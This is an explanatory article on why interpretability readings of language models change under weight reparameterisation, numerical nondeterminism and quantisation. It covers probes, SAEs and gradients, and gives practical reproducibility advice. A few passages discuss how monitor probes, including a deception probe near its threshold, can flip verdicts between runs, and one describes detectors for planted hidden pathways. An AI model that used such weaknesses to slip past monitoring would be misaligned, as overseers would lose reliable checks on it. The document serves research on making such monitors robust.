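**Rotating** the stream replaces h with Rh, where R is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. The library multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by R and replaces every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. With RMSNorm, and with g already folded, the normalised vector n becomes Rn because rotation preserves length. The next layer then computes WRᵀRn = Wn, as before. With LayerNorm, R must also leave the vector **1** unchanged. Karasan (2026) notes in *Representation Measurements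 Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods for quantising language models, rotate the residual stream in this way.

A three-entry stream, h = (4, 1, 1), shows how a rotation affects a probe. The probe tests for some property using the direction w = (1, 0, 0), and outputs "yes" if w · h is above 3. The next layer has one unit, which applies the weights (1, 0, −1) to the normalised stream. The rotation is a half turn around the direction **1** = (1, 1, 1), which sends each vector h to 2m**1** − h, where m is the mean of h's entries.

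| | Original | Centred | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream vector | (4, 1, 1) | (2, −1, −1) | (0, 3, 3) |
| After normalisation | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71) |
| Weights of the next unit | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Result in the next unit | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Probe score | 4, "yes" | 2, "no" | 0, "no" |

The model computes the same thing in all three versions, but the probe's score changes. If the researcher knows R, they can repair the probe by rotating it too. Its direction becomes Rw = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and its score on (0, 3, 3) is 4 again. Centring is harder to undo because it discards the mean, which contributed 2 of the original 4 points. But a probe that depends on the mean is measuring something that has no effect on the model's output.

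Training a new linear probe on the rotated activations usually solves the problem, since a linear probe is still linear after a rotation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) examines more generally which families of probes are preserved under such changes of coordinates, and identifies a hierarchy of polynomial probes that includes linear probes as a simple case. But a claim about a single coordinate, such as entry 1,205 of the residual stream, has no fixed meaning after a rotation.

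### How much real measurements change

Karasan tested rotations on five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, using a score for whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. To calculate the score, Karasan chose how many principal components of the activations to keep by comparing the activations with a version in which each coordinate's values were shuffled separately. Because the shuffling is done per coordinate, the comparison depends on the choice of axes.

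After rotation, each model's most probable output tokens stayed the same and log-probabilities changed by less than 0.0001, but 26% of the yes-or-no decisions changed in the median comparison. Reshuffling with a new random seed, without rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores based on inner products between activation vectors, which rotation preserves, changed by less than one ten-millionth and separated the texts about as well as the original score. Because the rotations were random, the 26% figure does not estimate how many decisions any particular quantiser would change.

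Gradients with respect to weights have a similar weakness. An attention score depends on the product of a query and a key, so multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves the output unchanged. But this divides the gradient for the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the key weights by c. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling heads in this way can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size. Across 66 tests on text classifiers, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling.

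In the most striking case, Kim used each of the two rankings to choose 22 heads to remove from a sentiment classifier. The two sets differed in four heads. The two versions made identical predictions before the removal, but afterward their accuracies were 50.92% and 94.84%.

Some gradient methods avoid the problem. Gradients with respect to the input don't change, and this rescaling cancels out in products of weights and gradients. The estimate for activation patching, (a* − a) · ∂m/∂a, is also unchanged by a rotation, because both factors rotate together.

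### Old probes and SAEs in TransformerLens

TransformerLens changed its default weight processing in 2026. Its older loader, HookedTransformer, folds normalisation weights and centres the writing weights and the unembedding matrix by default. Larson (2026) announced a new loader in *TransformerLens 3.0*, TransformerBridge, which keeps the original Hugging Face weights. Users can restore the old processing by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

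A probe or SAE trained with the old loader on GPT-2's residual stream therefore learned only from vectors with a mean of zero. In the new default mode, each vector keeps its mean, which shifts every probe score by that mean times the sum of the probe's weights. The inputs to an SAE's features shift in the same way. This raises no error, because the vectors still have the right number of dimensions.

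The user can switch on compatibility mode or subtract the mean from each residual stream vector before passing it to the old tool. The new default is right for a tool trained on the original weights. In Llama models, the residual stream should be the same with or without compatibility mode, because folding doesn't change it and centring isn't valid with RMSNorm. Readings taken after normalisation can still differ.

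Compatibility mode also folds each head's value bias into the attention layer's output bias. This works because each head's attention shares sum to one, so its value bias always adds the same constant. The layer's total output stays the same, but the contribution credited to each head changes. According to the guide, users should not switch the mode on twice, because it edits the weights in place, and they have to reload the model to recover the originals.

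The same name can also refer to different points in different models. In TransformerLens's compatibility mode, some names refer to the residual stream before normalisation in most models, but to the residual stream after attention in OLMo 2, which places its normalisation elsewhere. A paper should therefore describe the point of measurement in words as well as giving its name in the code.

### Telling rounding from a mistake

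The most direct check is to run both versions on the same token numbers and compare log-probabilities and activations layer by layer. The first layer that differs shows where to look. Small differences are normal even after a correct conversion, because changes that are equivalent in exact arithmetic round differently. (Rounding can also vary between two runs of one loaded model.)

Repeating the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic helps separate the two causes. TransformerLens advises contributors to treat the difference as a bug if it stays the same size, and as rounding noise if it shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude.

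Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because they send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts run. For Mixtral in 16-bit format, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the resulting logit errors have a standard deviation of about 0.002, and suggests leaving the weights unprocessed to reduce them.

### Adapters

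Many fine-tuned models consist of a base model and an adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter stores two thin matrices, A and B, and the fine-tuned weight matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the number of columns in B and α is a chosen scale. If a researcher forgets the adapter, the base model still runs. With the wrong α, the change to the weights is too strong or too weak.

The library can keep the adapter separate or merge it by storing W′ in place of W. The two options are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but merging in BF16 can erase small updates, such as 0.001 added to a weight between 0.5 and 1. Merging in FP32 and keeping the result in FP32 avoids this loss.

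Even the adapter's matrices aren't unique, because replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix G. A claim that the third column of B carries some behaviour may therefore depend on which of these equivalent pairs is used. Kim proves that deleting one such component can change the product by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the choice of G.

### What a paper should record

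For others to repeat its internal readings, a paper should give:

- the repository, commit hash and weight-file hashes, with the versions of the configuration and tokeniser;
- the format of the saved weights, the loaded weights, the buffers and the arithmetic;
- the library versions and the exact loading code;
- any folding, centring, rotation or rescaling, with the matrix R if there was a rotation;
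- each adapter's hash and scale, whether it was merged, and in which format;
- the layer, the token position and the exact point of each reading, including whether it comes before or after normalisation;
- the token numbers, log-probabilities and some activations for a few test prompts, including a long one.

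## Why the same weights and the same prompt can give different readings

Two researchers can load the same checkpoint in the same way, give it the same prompt and still record different activations. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms.

### The order of addition

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so the BF16 sum must be either 1 or 1.0078.

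- If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it gets 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.

In FP32 both orders give the same answer for these numbers, but the order can still change other sums by a smaller amount. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 from left to right gives 0.2, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives 0.20000002.

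In Llama 3.1 8B, each number a matrix multiplication outputs is typically a sum of 4,096 products. GPUs usually keep the running total in FP32 and round it to BF16 only at the end, so the errors are smaller than in the first example. But when a total lies almost halfway between two BF16 numbers, a tiny difference in FP32 determines which one the next layer receives.

### How other people's requests change the sum

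*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that when a language model processes text, the GPU routines called kernels add numbers in a fixed order as long as the input has the same shape. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The article therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish.

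On a server, the shape keeps changing because the server saves time by processing several requests together as a batch, and the batch tends to be larger when the server is busier. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every GPU core busy, so one core can add all 4,096 products of a sum. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each sum between two cores and add the two partial totals at the end. This groups the same products differently, which changes the rounding.

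The way an attention kernel splits up a sum can also depend on how many tokens of a request the server processes at once, and on how many keys and values it has already stored.

Most matrix multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result can depend on the other requests processed with it. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) confirms that matrix multiplication can give slightly different results for a vector processed alone and the same vector processed in a batch. The server would repeat its results exactly if it received all the same requests in the same batches, but each user controls only their own requests.

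Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable token. The replies included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

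### How much outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature 0. They ran each one in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning. Its answers to over 90% of the mathematics problems in MATH500 differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

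On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the standard deviation of this model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than two points in BF16. FP16 wasn't always steadier than BF16. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME'24, the standard deviation was 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16.

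The texts diverge where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose "have" and continued the text from that word.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities directly. They gave four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters ten test questions alongside other randomly chosen questions, and repeated this 50 times for each set-up. The set-ups covered three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip, with batch sizes from 2 to 16, all in BF16. They stopped each comparison when the texts diverged, so every probability they compared followed the same preceding tokens.

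Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The logits, in contrast, varied by similar amounts throughout. Softmax accounts for the difference. If rounding changes one token's logit by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.001. The smaller change comes from softmax and doesn't mean that a confident model has less noisy internals. The log-probability changes by about (1 − p)δ, which is close to the full δ for an unlikely token. Softmax therefore doesn't reduce the noise when a researcher measures a patching effect as a difference between logits or as the log-probability of an unlikely answer.

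Fu and colleagues found that the variation was similar across the four models and the four chips, and that it grew with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller batches. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Fu and colleagues measured the spread over repeated runs in one set-up, while Yuan and colleagues measured the spread between set-ups.

### A fixed text and a generated text

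When two runs process the same tokens, their activations differ only by accumulated rounding error. When each run generates its own text, once one token differs, every later reading describes a different text. Khatri (2026) measured the two cases separately in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

Khatri gave film reviews, text messages and general-knowledge questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, let each model generate 20 tokens at temperature 0, and recorded activations at four depths. The runs used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats. Khatri also trained 768 probes to recognise positive reviews or spam. The table shows the effect of changing only the batch size. The activation change is the length of the difference between two activation vectors, divided by the length of the first.

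| Format | Typical activation change at the end of the prompt | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs | Probe verdicts that change at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.5–1.3% | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% |
| FP16 | 0.13–0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.018% |
| FP32 | at most 0.00005% | none | none | none |

For the two larger models, BF16 was about eight times noisier than FP16, as expected from a format with three fewer fraction bits. The FP16 row omits Gemma-3-4B because its activations exceeded the largest number FP16 can store and became invalid. In Gemma, changing the batch size in BF16 changed the activations slightly more than switching from FP32 to BF16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). A paper that reports the number format but not the batch size can therefore omit the setting with the larger effect.

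The noise did not push activations in a consistent direction, grew little with depth, and rarely affected the probes. The same BF16 batch change altered the model's next token 15 times as often as it altered a probe's classification. This is because a probe only has to distinguish two well-separated classes, while the model selects from more than 100,000 tokens, several of which may be nearly tied.

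In generated text, by contrast, 2.8% of probe verdicts at the 20th generated token differed between runs, across all the format and batch changes that Khatri compared. The rate was 0.15% where the two runs had produced the same tokens at every position Khatri checked, and 12.9% where the tokens had diverged. The probes themselves were nearly as stable as before, and the verdicts differed mainly because the runs had generated different text.

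Most of this variation doesn't show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, average accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no". Average accuracy may be good enough for comparing two probes, but not for someone who wants to know whether a monitor would flag a particular conversation again.

Khatri's two classification tasks were easy, and commercial servers often use larger and less regular batches. A deception probe set to raise very few false alarms would probably have more cases near its threshold than these tasks did, so its classifications would change more often.

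### Readings that can change on a fixed text

A small rounding error produces a large change when the reading depends on choosing between nearly equal options or on a value that barely passes a cut-off. Several common interpretability tools make such choices or apply cut-offs.

Some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a value of 2.01 in one run gives a feature strength of 2.01, while a value of 1.99 in another gives zero. With an ordinary ReLU, a feature that goes from 0.01 to −0.01 also switches off, but its strength changes only from 0.01 to zero. Lists of active features are therefore more fragile than feature strengths, at least for an ordinary ReLU. Other SAEs keep only the k strongest features, so two features that nearly tie for last place can swap between runs.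 These effects follow from how SAEs work, but Khatri tested only probes and did not estimate how often the effects occur.

Rankings can also differ between runs. Khatri listed the ten texts whose activations were closest to those of a given text. The lists from two BF16 runs overlapped by 95%, although the overall arrangement of the activations had hardly changed. A list of the top ten attention heads or neurons can change in the same way if the tenth and eleventh have similar scores.

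In a mixture-of-experts model, a router at each expert layer makes such a choice when it sends a token to the few experts with the highest scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared these choices in two programs running the same model on identical tokens. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

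Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this also affects the logits. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences between two programs' logits were small and looked like BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were far larger, and these became more common as the programs sent tokens to different experts in more layers. A researcher studying a neuron in one expert may get no reading from the second run, because the token never reached that expert.

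Rounding differences can also change which intervention an optimisation method finds. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, trains a direction over many steps, each starting from the result of the last. If several directions work almost equally well, a rounding difference early in training can lead DAS to a different one.

### One experiment on two GPUs

Liu and Chen, who planted hidden pathways in working models, re-ran one of their GPT-2 configurations on a different GPU with the same code, settings and random seed. They then used AUROC to score their detectors on two tests. In the narrower test, the detectors had to identify which successful interventions would have failed without the planted pathway. In the broader test, they had to identify which of all the interventions drew more than half of their decision margin from the pathway.

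| Detector | Narrower test: first GPU | Narrower test: second GPU | Broader test: first GPU | Broader test: second GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detector from earlier research ("Algorithm 1") | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, after moving activity towards ordinary patterns | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

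On the narrower test, the first detector's score dropped by 0.21, from fairly useful to no better than chance. On the broader test, both versions of Liu and Chen's own detector gave almost exactly the same scores as before.

The interventions themselves differed between the two GPUs. On the first, 246 of 1,024 successes depended on the planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the second. Liu and Chen attribute this to differences in the DAS training and in the singular value decomposition (SVD), a calculation that finds the main directions in a set of activations. They used such directions to place the planted units, so the run on the second GPU probably tested somewhat different units as well as different interventions. Some of the change in AUROC may also be sampling error, since the second run had only 66 positive cases.

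One re-run can't establish how large such changes usually are, but it does make it risky to prefer one detector over another because of a 0.1 gap in a single configuration. Liu and Chen base their conclusions on averages over many configurations. They ran GPT-2 in FP32, so higher precision was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

### Differences between inference engines

An inference engine is a program that runs a trained model. Researchers often use two in one experiment. They generate replies in vLLM, which is fast, and then feed the saved text through Hugging Face Transformers, which makes it easy to record activations.

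Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this method to train probes that predict whether a model's code is correct. Klassert found "small but significant differences in token probabilities" between the two engines, so the recorded activations were not exactly those that produced the code, which the paper lists as a limitation. Both passes use the same text, so in a dense model the error should be similar to other rounding noise, but in a mixture-of-experts model the second pass may use different experts from the first.

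Changing the hardware usually affects a model's activations less than changing the model itself. *VeriLLM* (2025) compared the activations of Qwen2.5-7B on an Apple M4 chip and an NVIDIA RTX 5090, and found that quantising the model changed them substantially more than switching devices did.

### What researchers can do about it

The easiest remedy is to generate each reply once, save its token numbers and take every later reading from those tokens. In Khatri's experiment, this would have prevented nearly all the changed verdicts. It doesn't remove rounding error, however, or recover the exact activations of the original run. If those activations matter, the researcher has to record them while the model generates the text. *STONIC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the values that models express, requires this and forbids a second pass through Transformers. For mixture-of-experts models, Yu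 and colleagues describe routing replay, which makes the second program use the same experts as the first.

Running the model in FP32 makes rounding errors much smaller. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size in FP32 altered none of about 200,000 probe verdicts. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. Another drawback of FP32 is that an FP32 reading of a model served in BF16 describes a more precise computation than the one customers use. The difference is probably slight for most models, but Pythia-70M's predictions became much worse in BF16.

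Batch-invariant kernels keep the usual format but always add numbers in the same order. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 short replies from Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with standard vLLM and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another inference engine, adopted the approach. Thinking Machines also made a text-generation program and a training program produce identical results, so differences between engines can be avoided with additional engineering.

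These kernels guarantee the same result only on the same hardware with the same software versions. They don't make the result more accurate, because they repeat one of many possible rounding errors on every run. A feature that barely passes its threshold will therefore pass it every time and look more reliable than it is.

Because the same weights and prompt can give different readings, researchers should repeat important measurements and report the spread. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, a study of attacks on AI agents, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran each configuration three to five times at temperature 0 and accepted a difference only if it was statistically significant in every run. The repeats have to vary something relevant, because running the same batch on the same GPU again will usually give identical numbers and won't show what another laboratory would find. A better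 test changes the batch size and, if possible, the GPU and the engine. For optimised interventions, it should also change the random seed and repeat the training. For probes used as monitors, Khatri recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree between runs, instead of average accuracy.

### The case for keeping variability

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making deterministic inference the default. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and that a single fixed reply hides most of it. A model that refuses a dangerous request at temperature 0 may comply in a small share of random samples, so a test of one reply will underestimate the risk. They would rather have stable distributions, in which each kind of reply appears about as often each time someone repeats the test, and stable meaning, in which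 the substance stays the same even if the wording varies.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues are right about single replies, but their argument is mainly against testing only at temperature 0. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent random sampling. A researcher can draw 1,000 different replies with 1,000 random seeds and reproduce each one later on the same hardware and software. They also distinguish intended sampling from numerical noise, and accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits.

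The distinction between random sampling and numerical noise is especially important for internal readings, because sampling reflects the probabilities the model has learned, while the size of the noise depends on the number format, the kernels and how busy the server is. Numerical noise is still useful for testing robustness, since a feature or circuit that disappears when the batch size changes is a weak basis for a claim about the model. To run that test, researchers must be able to switch the noise off to separate its effects from those of the change they meant to make.

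## What quantisation does to features and activations

Quantisation changes a model's weights, so it alters the activations in much the same way on every run, whereas numerical noise varies between runs. Researchers usually study the 16-bit version of a model, while many people run it in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. A feature found in the 16-bit version helps to explain or monitor the quantised version only if the feature still responds to the same text there.

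### Rounding the weights

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight w with the closest of a set of evenly spaced values:

ŵ = s · clip(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here b is the number of bits, s is the gap between neighbouring values, and "clip" keeps the whole number within the range that b bits can store. The weight with the largest absolute value in each group determines that group's s and becomes ±127 at 8 bits or ±7 at 4 bits. The table shows how quantisation changes a row of four weights.

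| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 8 bits: stored number (gap 0.0055) | 127 | −58 | 20 | 7 |
| 8 bits: resulting weight | 0.7000 | −0.3197 | 0.1102 | 0.0386 |
| 4 bits: stored number (gap 0.1) | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 bits: resulting weight | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

How much the error matters depends on the input. If the row multiplies the activations (1, 1, 1, 10), the exact result is 0.89. The 8-bit weights give 0.876, but the 4-bit weights give only 0.50, because the fourth weight has become zero and its input is large.

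Two widely used methods use sample text to reduce these errors. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in stages. After each stage, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel the error in the layer's output. Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply large activations and scales down those activations to compensate. In the example, doubling the fourth weight to 0.08 makes it round to 0.1 instead of zero. Its input is halved to 5, so it contributes 0.5, much closer to the correct 0.4.

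The quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tested quantised models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B lost 1.3 points with GPTQ, 2.5 with AWQ and 43.3 with round-to-nearest. But Gemma-3-27B lost 18.8 points with AWQ even at 8 bits, and only 0.2 with round-to-nearest at 8 bits.

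### Comparing features before and after

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured how round-to-nearest quantisation changes individual SAE features. Duan rounded the attention and MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, but not the embeddings or normalisation weights, then ran the original and rounded versions of each model on the same Wikipedia tokens (500,000 for Gemma and 200,000 for Pythia). Duan recorded the residual stream after one layer (layer 12 in Gemma and layer 4 in Pythia) and passed both sets of activations through the same published SAE. Because the SAE was frozen, any change in a feature had to come from the model.

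For each feature, Duan calculated the Pearson correlation between its strengths in the two versions. If x_t is the feature's strength at token t in the original model and y_t is its strength in the rounded one, the correlation is

c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Duan counted a feature as surviving if c was above 0.9, as degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

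| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Gemma-2-2B: damaged | Pythia-70M: survived | Pythia-70M: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | 98.3% | 0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | 62.4% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | 38.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | 14.5% | 37.7% |

At 8 bits almost every feature survived. At 6 bits nearly half of Gemma's features failed the test, but all of them kept a correlation of at least 0.5, so they were degraded but not lost. At 4 bits most of Gemma's features bore little resemblance to the originals.

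The measurement seems sound. Comparing the 16-bit Pythia with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, and different random samples of text gave nearly the same survival rate. But the 0.9 threshold is a convention. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features would survive with a threshold of 0.8, but only 44% with one of 0.95. Correlation also ignores changes of scale. If a feature became half as strong on every token, c would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed strength might stop working.

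The survival rate also depends heavily on the layer. At layer 2 of Pythia, 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% at layer 4. Duan presents the comparison as a check that the pattern holds across layers, and survival does fall with fewer bits in both. But the gap between the layers is too large for either to represent the whole model. Later layers inherit errors from earlier ones, which may explain part of the gap, and each layer also has its own SAE.

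All these percentages leave out features that were active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer in the original model, which make up 56% of the features in Gemma's SAE and 83% of those in Pythia's. If an auditor is looking for a feature that responds to an unusual topic, such as nerve agents, it may well be among those Duan didn't count.

### Why weak features suffer most

The best single predictor of a feature's survival was its peak activation, the greatest strength it reached anywhere in the text. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peaks survived in Gemma and 13% in Pythia, compared with 92% and 96% of the quarter with the highest peaks.

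A simple model shows why. Suppose quantisation changes a feature's strength from x to x + n, where n is an error unrelated to x. If σx and σn are the standard deviations of the two, then

c = σx / √(σx² + σn²)

In this model, a feature fails once the error's standard deviation reaches about 48% of the feature's own. With an error of σn = 0.5, a strong feature with σx = 2 has a correlation of 0.97 and survives, while a weak one with σx = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 and fails. A feature with a low peak can't vary much, so a small error is enough to make it fail. Weak features are also more likely to lie close to the SAE's activation threshold, so the error is more likely to switch them on or off.

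Duan gives the same explanation but doesn't measure the error in each feature separately. The data support it indirectly. A regression using only four statistics from the 16-bit model, including a feature's peak activation and how often it was active, predicted which features would survive quantisation, with an AUROC of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.92 for Pythia. A researcher could therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantising the model.

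One might expect rarely active features to be the most fragile, but in both models the frequently active ones failed more often.

### Whether perplexity misses the damage

Developers often judge a quantised model by its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. Duan argues that a model's features can change substantially even when its perplexity looks fine. The table gives the original perplexities and the changes after rounding. Duan measured Gemma's perplexity first in separate chunks of 256 tokens and then with a sliding window, which gives the model more of the preceding text.

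| Bits | Gemma-2-2B, chunks | Gemma-2-2B, sliding window | Pythia-70M, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 459 | 46 | 68 |
| 8 | +2.62% | +0.82% | +1.02% |
| 7 | −5.65% | −6.49% | +2.26% |
| 6 | +3.99% | −3.45% | +14.72% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by about 6%, although 18.7% of its features no longer met the survival threshold. The improvement appeared in all five random samples of text, so it wasn't a sampling accident. At 6 bits, perplexity improved when measured with a sliding window but got slightly worse when measured in chunks, and only 51.3% of features survived.

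The original perplexity values are a problem for this argument. Gemma-2-2B is about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M, yet its perplexity on chunked text was almost seven times as high. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two models split text into different tokens and Pythia's chunks were twice as long. But such a large gap, when a larger model would normally do better, suggests that something in the set-up was hurting Gemma's performance. One possible cause is a missing start token. Gemma's input should begin with one, and cutting a long stream of tokens into chunks may leave most chunks without it.

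This weakens the evidence in two ways. A small random change can easily improve a model that is predicting badly, for instance by making its wrong answers less confident, so the 6% gain may not occur under normal conditions. The survival rates also come from the chunked runs, so if those runs put Gemma in an unusual state, the SAE was processing activations unlike those it was trained on.

Pythia had no such problem, and its perplexity got steadily worse as features failed. It is still a milder example of Duan's point, because at 7 bits 13.7% of its layer 4 features fell below the threshold while perplexity rose by only 2.3%, which many users would accept. Perplexity also can't show which layers are damaged. When it rose by 14.7% at 6 bits, layer 4 lost 37.6% of its features and layer 2 lost 0.05%.

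The general claim is therefore right, since a single average over a model's outputs can't guarantee that its features are intact, but the Gemma figures are a poor guide to how large the mismatch usually is. They may also overstate what happens in deployed models. Duan simulated quantisation by rounding the weights and storing the results as ordinary floating-point numbers. That reproduces the rounding error, but only for plain round-to-nearest with one scale for each output of a matrix. GPTQ, AWQ or smaller groups of weights would probably preserve more features at 4 bits. (Quantisers that rotate the residual stream would need a matching rotation of the SAE.)

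Duan also didn't test what the changed features do. A feature's effect on the model's answers might stay the same at a correlation of 0.85 and change at 0.95.

### Why an old SAE can still seem to work

Studies of pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, are more reassuring. They are relevant because pruning and quantisation seem to harm mostly the same features. Duan pruned the smallest weights from both models until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both.

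Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the attention and MLP weights from Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and usual input size. At layer 12, an SAE trained on the original model explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. When they replaced the pruned model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction, the old SAE changed the output probabilities less than the new one did. They concluded that retraining the SAE may be unnecessary, but left quantised models for later work.

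Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found even better reconstruction in Gemma 3 1B. The official SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 2.4% after Wanda removed half of the weights. They recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep using existing SAEs, at least at moderate levels of pruning.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a model still works. In the same paper, removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could barely predict text, but the SAE could still reconstruct the model's activations almost perfectly.

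Suppose, for example, that an activation vector is the sum of ten features in perpendicular directions. One feature has a standard deviation of 10 and the other nine have 0.5 each, so the total variance is 100 + 9 × 0.25 = 102.25. Compression then adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature.

The errors have a total variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is only 2.4% of the original vector's variance. The strong feature has a correlation of 0.999 with its original values, but each of the nine weak features has a correlation of 0.71, which is below the 0.9 threshold.

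Reconstruction is an even more lenient test, because the SAE has to rebuild the compressed model's vector, not the original one. If it measures the ten altered strengths and adds the features back together at those strengths, it rebuilds that vector exactly and scores 100%, even though most of the features now respond differently. A good score therefore shows that the old features can still describe the new activations, but not that each feature responds to the same text as before.

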